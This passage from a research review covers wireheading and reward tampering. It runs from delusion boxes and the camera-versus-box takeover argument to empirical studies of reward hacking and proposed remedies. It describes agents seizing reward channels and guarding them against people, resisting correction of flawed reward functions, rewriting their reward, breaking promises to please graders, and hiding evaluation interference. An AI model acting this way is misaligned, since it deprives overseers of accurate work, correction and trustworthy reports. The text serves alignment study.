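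Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker's behavior to drug use, except that this agent keeps its ability to reason. It also still sees the world, because it only needs to overwrite the reward. The other two agents have to replace their observations, so they stop seeing the world when they use the box.

### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge seeker tries to minimize the prior probability of its history by making observations that contradict as many programs as possible.

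Suppose the programs that still fit an agent's history have a total weight of one thousandth, and all of them include a box. If the agent makes the box show a blank screen, all the programs predict this, so none drops out and the total weight stays the same. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, each observation might eliminate half the remaining weight. After ten observations, the total would be about one millionth, and the agent prefers this lower total. Orseau explained the intuition in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), saying that an agent can't add new knowledge to the world by itself because it already knows what it would be adding.

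Ring and Orseau make this claim only for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. Such an agent can still seek knowledge because it predicts the results of its actions with the true probabilities but scores the resulting history by the prior $\rho$. It therefore knows in advance which observations would teach the most to an agent that starts with only the prior, and the box doesn't provide them. A learning agent has to find this out and may try the box in the process. Ring and Orseau expected it to end up behaving similarly, but they didn't prove it.

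They present all their results as "statements" supported by "arguments," with proofs only where possible. Hibbard agrees that the arguments for the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, soon filled part of this gap for the knowledge seeker. He proved that for certain horizon functions, the learning version is strongly asymptotically optimal, so its success at gaining knowledge approaches the best possible.

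This result holds only for deterministic worlds. If the world contains real randomness, each coin toss halves the probability of the history, even when the agent knows that the coin is fair and learns nothing from the toss. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. A box that could toss coins would attract the agent just as much. Hibbard says the original argument requires that the box can't produce random observations and that the agent can't already predict its environment.

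Aslanides saw the problem when he tested two agents that seek improbable observations in his mazes. Both stopped exploring when they found the dispenser, whose random payouts were the only noise in the maze. After 200 cycles they had explored about two thirds of the tiles. Since the noise and the reward came from the same tile, these agents also collected more reward than the approximation of AIXI, which was designed to maximize reward. Aslanides found no convincing explanation for why they outperformed it.

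Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by changing what counts as knowledge. The new utility is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

$$u = \text{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \text{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

Here $w$ is the set of weights on the candidate environments, and Ent is their entropy, which measures how spread out they are. The agent gains nothing from tossing a coin it knows to be fair, or from seeing random images from a box it has programmed itself, because neither changes the weights. Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape. In Aslanides's tests with a less restrictive model of the maze, the agent explored nearly 99% of the tiles in 200 cycles, compared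 with about 87% and 73% for the two agents that sought improbable observations.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, an agent risks nothing by using the box. The agent in Aslanides's maze could do whatever it liked after reaching the special tile, because nothing there could harm it. In Ring and Orseau's second model, the agent can be harmed. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), had let the environment read the agent's program. The second model also lets the environment change the program, though the environment still doesn't run it. The agent counts as dead once its original program is lost, even if percepts continue to arrive.

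For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 whenever its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They then argue that the best possible reward seeker behaves exactly like the survival agent under the following conditions:

- The reward seeker already knows its environment and has access to a delusion box.
- Its program can change only into a "simpleton," which always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0.
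- The box can replace the reward without hiding any other information about the world.

As long as its program is intact, the best reward seeker makes the box report a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces that program, the reward is 0. The survival agent's utility is likewise 1 if the original program survives and 0 otherwise. Both agents weigh the future in the same way, so they make the same choices.

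The effect on behavior can be large. Suppose an agent with a box that supplies the maximum reward of 1 per cycle looks 100 cycles ahead, and in each cycle there is a 1% chance that it permanently becomes a simpleton. It can expect a total reward of about 63. If it could reduce the danger to 0.1% per cycle by guarding its computer, it could expect about 95. The agent therefore has a reason to guard its computer but gains nothing by doing the task its designers gave it, because the box already supplies the maximum reward.

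The equivalence fails without the second condition. If the replacement program also kept the reward at 1, the reward seeker would lose nothing by the change, but the survival agent would still try to prevent it. Ring and Orseau think the conclusion applies more generally and that a learning agent should come to behave the same way, but they don't prove either claim.

An agent that cares only about survival also has a reason to stop learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's program for one cycle whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it never takes the action again, even if the action has since become useful for survival.

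The other agents face harder choices because the box hides the dangers they need to watch for. The goal seeker might first find a safe place and then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. It might instead pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous. The prediction seeker has to give up correct predictions whenever it looks at the world to check for danger.

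The knowledge seeker also needs to survive, because it can seek out surprising observations only while its program is intact. This makes it more cautious, but survival isn't enough, since an intact program can still run out of surprises. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that it could still harm people by taking resources or uncovering secrets to help it learn. He also wants a remedy that works for agents with other goals, and proposes defining utility on the state of the world that the agent infers from its observations.

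## Whether reward stands for the task or only for itself

An agent needs some reason to believe that a delusion box would work before it uses one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that ordinary training gives an advanced agent enough reason, even if it has never touched its reward channel. The agent would notice that its reward might depend only on the channel, test the idea, and then take control of the channel and use resources to protect it.

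### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

The argument starts with a magic box that correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how well the world is going. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box removes the designers' usual worry that they are measuring the wrong thing, so any remaining problem comes from how the measurement reaches the agent.

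The agent has to learn from experience what determines its reward. Two of its hypotheses are:

- **The box hypothesis:** the reward is the number on the box.
- **The camera hypothesis:** the reward is the number that the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two hypotheses have always predicted the same rewards, so their relative odds have never changed. Training the agent for longer or making the box more accurate doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

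The agent can test the two hypotheses by writing a 1 on a card and holding it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 at that moment, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because its reward comes from the camera, so it can rule out the box hypothesis. This test always favors the camera hypothesis, which is not the one the designers wanted the agent to believe. The lamp in the locked room was different, because no action could show the agent whether its reward stood for the lamp.

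The same problem arises when a person, rather than a box, provides the reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem as distinguishing a message from its referent, the thing the message is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. If the designers enter a 0 whenever they catch the agent with a card, that also fits the hypothesis that only the entered number counts, since the agent has learned only that people enter a low number when they see it interfere.

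### Six assumptions

The argument applies to agents that learn their goal from data and plan ahead in a world they don't fully know. It relies on six assumptions, each supporting a different step.

| Assumption | Step it supports |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment | It thinks of the camera hypothesis |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It runs a test if the test is worth the cost |
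| It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | It considers the camera hypothesis likely enough to test |
| A test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true | The test is worth the cost |
| If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Some plan would give the agent lasting control of its reward |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | People fail to stop the plan |

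A small calculation shows how the first four work together. Suppose the agent has 1000 cycles left and earns 0.6 per cycle by doing its job. The test takes one cycle, and if the box hypothesis is true, it costs the agent at most that cycle's 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the card in place and earn 1 per cycle, a total gain of 400. With $q$ as the probability of the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile if

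$$400\,q > 0.6\,(1-q),$$

which is true once $q$ exceeds about 0.15%. The agent can therefore think the camera hypothesis very unlikely and still have good reason to test it.

After the test, the agent can get the maximum reward in every cycle, so it can raise its expected total only by making it more likely that the camera will keep seeing a 1. In a popular article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera, so the agent would seek all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. The benefit of each extra precaution shrinks but never reaches zero, and the agent has no better use for the energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would then have no energy left for things like growing food.

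### Where the argument is weakest

The assumption about bias is hard to check. For AIXI, the bias is the difference in length between the programs for the two hypotheses. Both programs have to simulate the box, the camera and the rest of the room, and they differ only in which number they return as the reward, so the difference may be just a few bits. In the example above, 10 bits would be enough to stop the agent from running the test, but if it had a million cycles left, stopping it would take about 20, because it would have more to gain. AIXI's prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, so designers could in principle choose one that makes the program for the camera hypothesis much longer. That protection might not last. If glare once made the camera read 0.6 as 0.8 while the agent's other sensors showed 0.6, the reward of 0.8 would contradict the box hypothesis without any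 test. For a trained neural network, nobody knows how to measure or set the bias in bits.

Tests may also put more reward at risk than the argument assumes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that engineers notice the card at once and switch the agent off for good. Using the card then raises the expected total from 600 to 900 if the camera hypothesis is true, but lowers it from 600 to 540 if the box hypothesis is true. The test is worthwhile only if $q$ exceeds 1/6, about a hundred times the earlier threshold. Good supervision can therefore deter an agent that considers the camera hypothesis unlikely. It deters a more capable agent less, because such an agent could make the test look like an accident.

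The last two assumptions concern power. The claim that an agent can probably do anything theory doesn't forbid is a rule of thumb, and it depends heavily on the agent having "enough possible actions." A program that can only print chess moves may have no way to reach its reward channel. If both assumptions about power fail, the agent still has a reason to seize the channel but may be unable to. The Oxford article and the one in The Decoder both make the danger to humanity conditional on two assumptions, which The Decoder identifies as these two.

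In the Oxford article, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions. Researchers have proposed doing this by shortening an agent's planning horizon, making it pessimistic or having it imitate people.

### Turner's objection

The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. AIXI is, by definition, but a trained system might not be, as Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If it were rewarded for eating pizza, for example, it would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. Turner doubts that reinforcement learning, as developers usually practice it, produces such agents.

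The reason lies in how a common family of training methods, called policy gradient methods, uses reward. After the system takes an action $a$ following history $h$ and receives a reward $r$, the training program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\alpha$ is a small step size and $b$ is a baseline, such as the recent average reward. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. The training program's rule uses the reward, but the network itself need not predict or even represent it. Training changes the network's habits, and the habits that earned reward may be aimed at something else, such as making pizza.

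This kind of training can only strengthen actions that the system has tried. If a system has a one in a billion chance of tampering with its reward in any episode, and training lasts a million episodes, the chance that it tampers even once is about 0.1%. The reward for tampering, however large, therefore almost certainly never enters the formula.

People may be partly driven by reward and still refuse some forms of it. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggests that a mathematician would probably turn down a drug that gave the feeling of having solved the Riemann hypothesis. That feeling may have helped shape the mathematician's interests, but the mathematician wants a proof.

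None of this applies to AIXI, which adds up the predicted reward for every plan, including plans it has never tried, and picks the plan with the highest total. It can therefore assign a high value to holding up the card before it has ever touched one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that AIXI and similar agents would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, so that they could intervene in their own reward. Turner's essay doesn't dispute this. In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

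### Trained systems that plan

Most powerful systems fall somewhere between AIXI and an agent that only follows trained habits. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that plan with learned predictions of reward. MuZero, for example, searches through possible moves and compares the rewards and values that its network predicts for them. If such a planner's model predicts that tampering will bring more reward, the search will find that plan, even if the system never tampered during training.

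The planner's model learned to predict reward from data that fit both the box hypothesis and the camera hypothesis, so its prediction for the card depends on how the network generalizes to a situation absent from its training data. It may well predict that the reward will follow the box, and then the planner has no reason to hold up the card until something corrects the prediction. For these systems, the argument depends mostly on the assumption about bias.

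A language model could also come to plan for reward, even though its training algorithm contains no planner. Developers train many models with policy gradient methods, but the models reason in text before they act. If reasoning about what the grader rewards leads to better scores, training will reinforce that reasoning. Turner's account of the update rule would still be correct, but the trained model would behave somewhat like the system Cohen and colleagues describe. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

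### Flawed tests and seized channels

Experiments on "reward hacking" often cover two kinds of behavior. Africa and Ting use the term broadly, for any exploitation of a badly specified reward, and reserve "wireheading" for cases where the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. An agent that passes a coding test by hardcoding the expected answers exploits a flawed test, while one that edits the file storing its score controls the reward channel. Better tests would prevent the hardcoding, but even a perfect test doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the result.

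The argument about the camera assumes that the magic box is a perfect test, so only control of the channel is directly relevant to it. Most of the numbers from current models are about flawed tests, or combine flawed tests with control of the channel.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when acting as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

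Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent did its job badly and harmed the other team, but it didn't tamper with its reward. Because such cases count as cheating, the overall cheating rates don't measure how often models try to control the reward channel. But the rates for two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight, so cheating is far from inevitable in capable systems.

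*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on flawed tests, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents learned that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When agents moved to a new problem and the record was empty again, 70% of those who had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

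Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected," which is the most informative result for the theory. An agent planning to get its work accepted would have avoided a method that had just failed, unless it distrusted the label. Much of the cheating looks more like imitation than calculation of reward. This fits Turner's view that models learn habits, although cheating out of habit still makes their work less reliable.

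### Tampering in small worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested both kinds of behavior by turning a set of older grid games into text. The prompts gave the models the grid, their position in it and the possible actions, but not the goal or the rules for reward. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao ran each model for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

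Tomato Watering is the game closest to the camera story. The agent should keep a garden of tomatoes watered, but when it stands on one particular tile, all the tomatoes look watered to it, even the dry ones. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, so the tile works as a small delusion box.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
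| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available observed reward, so it used the tile far less effectively than it could have. A model that didn't know the rules could also have moved onto the tile by chance. A good hidden score can also mislead. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

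In another game, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it gets reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the reward from one arrow, and averaged an observed reward of 9.43. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07. Stepping back and forth earned less reward than completing laps, so it is a poor example of maximizing reward. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, in games that did not include Tomato Watering, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which made them settle on the first strategy that earned reward before they had found a safer one. AIXI can also stop exploring too early, but because of its beliefs about what it would find.

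The models in Africa and Ting's experiment graded their own answers, so they controlled the reward channel. They were trained with REINFORCE, one of the two methods Turner names, and had to output a grade in every round. They inflated their grades, which is the expected result of REINFORCE's update rule when a system regularly tries tampering.

A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues comes closer to the case of an agent that turns to a channel it has never used. They trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nothing in their training had rewarded doing so. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than 1% of cases, after an artificial training sequence that may never arise naturally. Further training against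 gaming reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. The result weakens one reading of Turner's objection, that a system that has never tampered has no learned behavior that would lead it to tamper, because habits learned from flawed tests can occasionally extend to the reward channel.

### Models that follow the grader

How often a model cheats doesn't show what it is trying to do. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means getting high reward through unintended actions, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would get high reward and acting on it. A game-playing program that spins its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any idea of what a reward is. A model that could hardcode the answers to a test, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it. This model would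 look honest in a count of cheats, so a cheating rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cares about the task or from one that cares about the grader.

The problem is the same as with the box and the camera, since in ordinary use the two explanations predict the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believe about their grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$ of the model's output and the developer wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often the output has the feature, the measure is

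$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer doesn't}) - R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's taste when it conflicts with the users'. The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might follow it to please users, assuming they share it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or the developer. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool.

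| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents attribute the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late model therefore kept its promise mainly when it expected honesty to score well. Over the same training run, the model also sided with the grader more often on trivial programming style choices. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed much less. In another example, a user asked for a random odd number, and the late model answered 4 because a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

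Training a model to exploit flawed tests can also encourage it to care about the grader, though the two are different. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like a reward optimizer. They count against a broad reading of Turner's objection, but not against the narrower claim that reward need not become the goal. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project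 on a different model, so it doesn't show what in o3's training made the difference.

Doing what the grader rewards does not go as far as taking control of the reward channel. The o3 models did what they believed the grader would reward, and the experiment gave them no chance to replace the grader's verdict with their own. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself. It is unclear what such a model would do without a grader, whereas AIXI always has a reward signal to maximize.

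Some models do interfere with their evaluation and hide it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." It left the scoring alone, so it did not control the reward channel. But the case is relevant to the assumption that an agent risks little by running tests, because a model that can hide its interference risks much less by trying it.

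## Defining the goal on something other than the incoming signal

The camera-and-box argument applies to an agent whose goal is the reward it receives. Designers could instead give the agent a goal that depends on something else, such as the state of the room. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and each removes the incentive for some kinds of interference but not others.

### Where an action can interfere

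The state of the world determines the observation, and a reward function takes the observation as input and outputs the reward signal. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so it is also part of the world, and the agent's actions can interfere at every step.

For example, a cleaning robot might have a reward program that estimates from a camera image what fraction of the floor is clean, and sends the robot that estimate as its reward. Dust keeps settling, so about 80% of the floor is clean at any time if the robot cleans, and about 20% if it doesn't.

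| What the robot does | What it changes | Clean floor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | the state | 80% | 0.8 |
| Covers its camera with a photograph of a clean floor | the observation | 20% | 1 |
| Edits the reward function so that it always returns 1 | the reward function | 20% | 1 |
| Overwrites the result with a 1 | the reward signal | 20% | 1 |

A robot that maximizes incoming reward prefers any of the last three actions to cleaning.

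*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such cases with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to its goal only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to the quantity it maximizes. Most of the remedies remove such a path. A path makes the motive possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, an agent has no reason to edit a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

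### Scoring the future with the present reward function

One remedy removes the motive for the last two actions in the table. The agent imagines possible futures and scores them with the reward function it has now, even if that function would have changed by then. At time $k$, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

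Here $S_t$ is the state at a future time $t$, and $R(S_t;\theta)$ is its reward according to version $\theta$ of the reward function. The robot predicts that editing its reward program would leave the floor 20% clean, which its current program scores at 0.2, while cleaning scores 0.8. Overwriting the signal doesn't raise the score either, because the robot no longer adds up the rewards it would receive.

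Schmidhuber proposed this rule for his Gödel machines. Everitt and Hutter called it simulation optimization in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), and it was later called current-reward-function optimization.

The rule doesn't specify whether the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behavior. Everitt and colleagues show the effect of this choice in a grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the first reward function rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on switches that determine whether rocks and diamonds count as +1 or −1.

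| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes incoming reward | sets both switches to +1 and collects everything |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behavior | avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if it will always keep it | doesn't avoid the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |

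The second agent protects its reward function, including the mistake in it. The third agent accepts correction, but it would also do nothing to prevent an accident from damaging its reward function. It can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area that it must remove after the correction. Which design is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidents or about being unable to correct the agent.

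Both designs require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The second agent might also edit its function to learn from the user's reaction, unless the function carries no information about how the world works.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the idea to practical algorithms that learn the value of actions. But scoring futures with the present function doesn't solve the problem with the camera. The formula above takes the state as input, while the robot's program takes images. In a future where a photograph covers the lens, those images show a clean floor, so the present program gives them a 1.

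### Scoring the inferred state of the world

Hibbard's answer is to compute utility from the agent's own model of the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first learns a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the states that are likely according to that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. The robot's history includes the action of covering its lens, so the model's estimate of the clean part of the floor stays at 20%, and the robot gains nothing from the photograph.

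In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent guesses the value of a bit that the world sets at random every fourth step and otherwise leaves alone. The agent can observe the bit or replace its observation with any value it likes. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its latest guess matches the actual bit. The agent prefers to observe the bit, because it is then right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it always replaced its observation, it could only guess and would average 0.5.

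For this to work, the agent has to discover that the bit is separate from its observation of the bit. It can do so by overriding the observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

The agent avoids deluding itself because it needs accurate knowledge to gain utility. That reason disappears in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned perfectly, where false observations would neither help nor harm it. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it works for a general class of agents.

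The harder task is to connect the utility function to a model that the agent hasn't yet learned when the designers write the function. Hibbard suggests that they supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, for the agent to match to structures in that model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Designers who know nothing about the environment can't write such specifications.

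Even an excellent predictive model may leave out what the designers care about. In the example of the lamp in the locked room, the shorter program predicted every percept just as well without representing the lamp, so a utility function about the lamp would have nothing in that program to refer to. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about trained models. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. The state of the floor meets this condition as long as the robot can take the photograph down and look.

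The difficulty remains in recent work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) trains a small system on a measure of the care recipient's actual state instead of on reports about that state, which removes the incentive to falsify a report. A language model would first have to work out from its input who needs what, and the paper leaves open whether large models form an internal description of this.

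Models also change as they learn. Suppose the robot stores its belief as two numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means the floor is probably clean. After further training, the same belief might appear as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes the first number as the probability of a clean floor would then reward the robot for leaving the floor dirty. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing, while one that plans as if the model will stay the same has no reason to.

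Everitt and colleagues combine this second kind of agent with the rule of using the present reward function. The resulting agent has no reason to tamper with either the function or its input, however capable it is. This guarantee requires that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, that the model and the reward function influence the world only through the agent's actions, and that the agent have well-defined channels for actions and observations. Much of the dualistic assumption therefore remains, even though the reward process is now part of the world. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the reward function is a good one. For example, a robot that correctly values a clear floor might still throw away papers its owner had left there.

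### Treating reward as evidence about the goal

Writing a utility function for a model's internal states is much harder than giving a reward when the room looks good. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent therefore still receives a reward but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it tries to learn and maximize.

Defining the goal as a utility function over states, and treating reward as evidence about that function, doesn't by itself change the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent reaches state $s$ and receives reward $r$. Only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$ fit this evidence, so the agent's expected utility is $r$, and it makes the same choices as an agent that maximizes reward.

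An example adapted from the paper's chess-playing agent shows what goes wrong. Suppose the robot finds toys all over the floor. It assigns probability ⅔ to the owner wanting them cleared away and ⅓ to the owner wanting them left for a game. A cleared floor is worth 0 in both cases. Leaving the toys is worth −1 if the owner wants them cleared away and 1 if the owner wants them left.

| Plan | Reward the robot expects to receive | Its expected utility |
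|---|---|---|
| Clear the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the toys | −1 with probability ⅔, 1 with probability ⅓ | −⅓ |
| Leave the toys and fix the reward sensor at 1 | 1 for certain | 1 |

The third plan looks best because a reward of 1 fits only the hypothesis that the owner wants the toys left. The robot would be arranging its evidence to make an easier goal look like the right one.

The proposed remedy is a constraint that compares two forecasts of the reward in each state. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive $r$, including the effects of any tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent may take an action only if

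$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action could lead to. With the sensor fixed, the robot is certain to receive a 1, but its beliefs about the owner give a 1 only probability ⅓. The constraint rules out this plan, and clearing the floor is the better of the two that remain.

Under the constraint, an action $a$ is worth

$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\Big[\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)\Big],$$

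where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the agent's present belief in utility function $u$. The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. In the same way, deciding to open the fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk inside, but looking does.

Designers have to make the two forecasts agree whenever nothing has tampered with the reward, but they don't have to list the forbidden actions or find the reward sensor in the agent's model. In a toy experiment with ten possible utility functions, two states known to be free of tampering were enough to work out a suitable $C$. The reward maximizer always chose a state with a faked maximum reward, while under most settings the constraint left only untampered states to choose from. How to find suitable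 forecasts for a rich set of utility functions remained an open question, and the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward.

The constraint also fails if the agent gives too much weight to a utility function that values the sensor reading itself. "The world is good when the reward sensor shows a 1" is a utility function over states, because the sensor is part of the state. This is the camera hypothesis again. It fits every reward the agent could receive, with or without tampering, so the agent avoids acting on it only if the prior probability of this function is low enough.

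Other proposals aim to stop the agent from influencing what it learns about its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent can't manipulate a learning process that has this property, which it calls uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues analyze two ways to build one in their work on reward tampering:

- The agent can try to maximize the reward function its designers intended, using their feedback as evidence about it. It then has a motive to make the feedback more informative, which is usually good but might lead it to interrogate its owner. The designers must specify how feedback relates to their intentions, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this relationship from data.
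- The agent can predict which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then maximizes that function in the real world. Editing the real function doesn't change the prediction, but the agent may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

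An agent may receive a false reward without planning to. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that steps into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. They distinguish the true reward of each state from the observed reward, which may be corrupt. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the world from the start.

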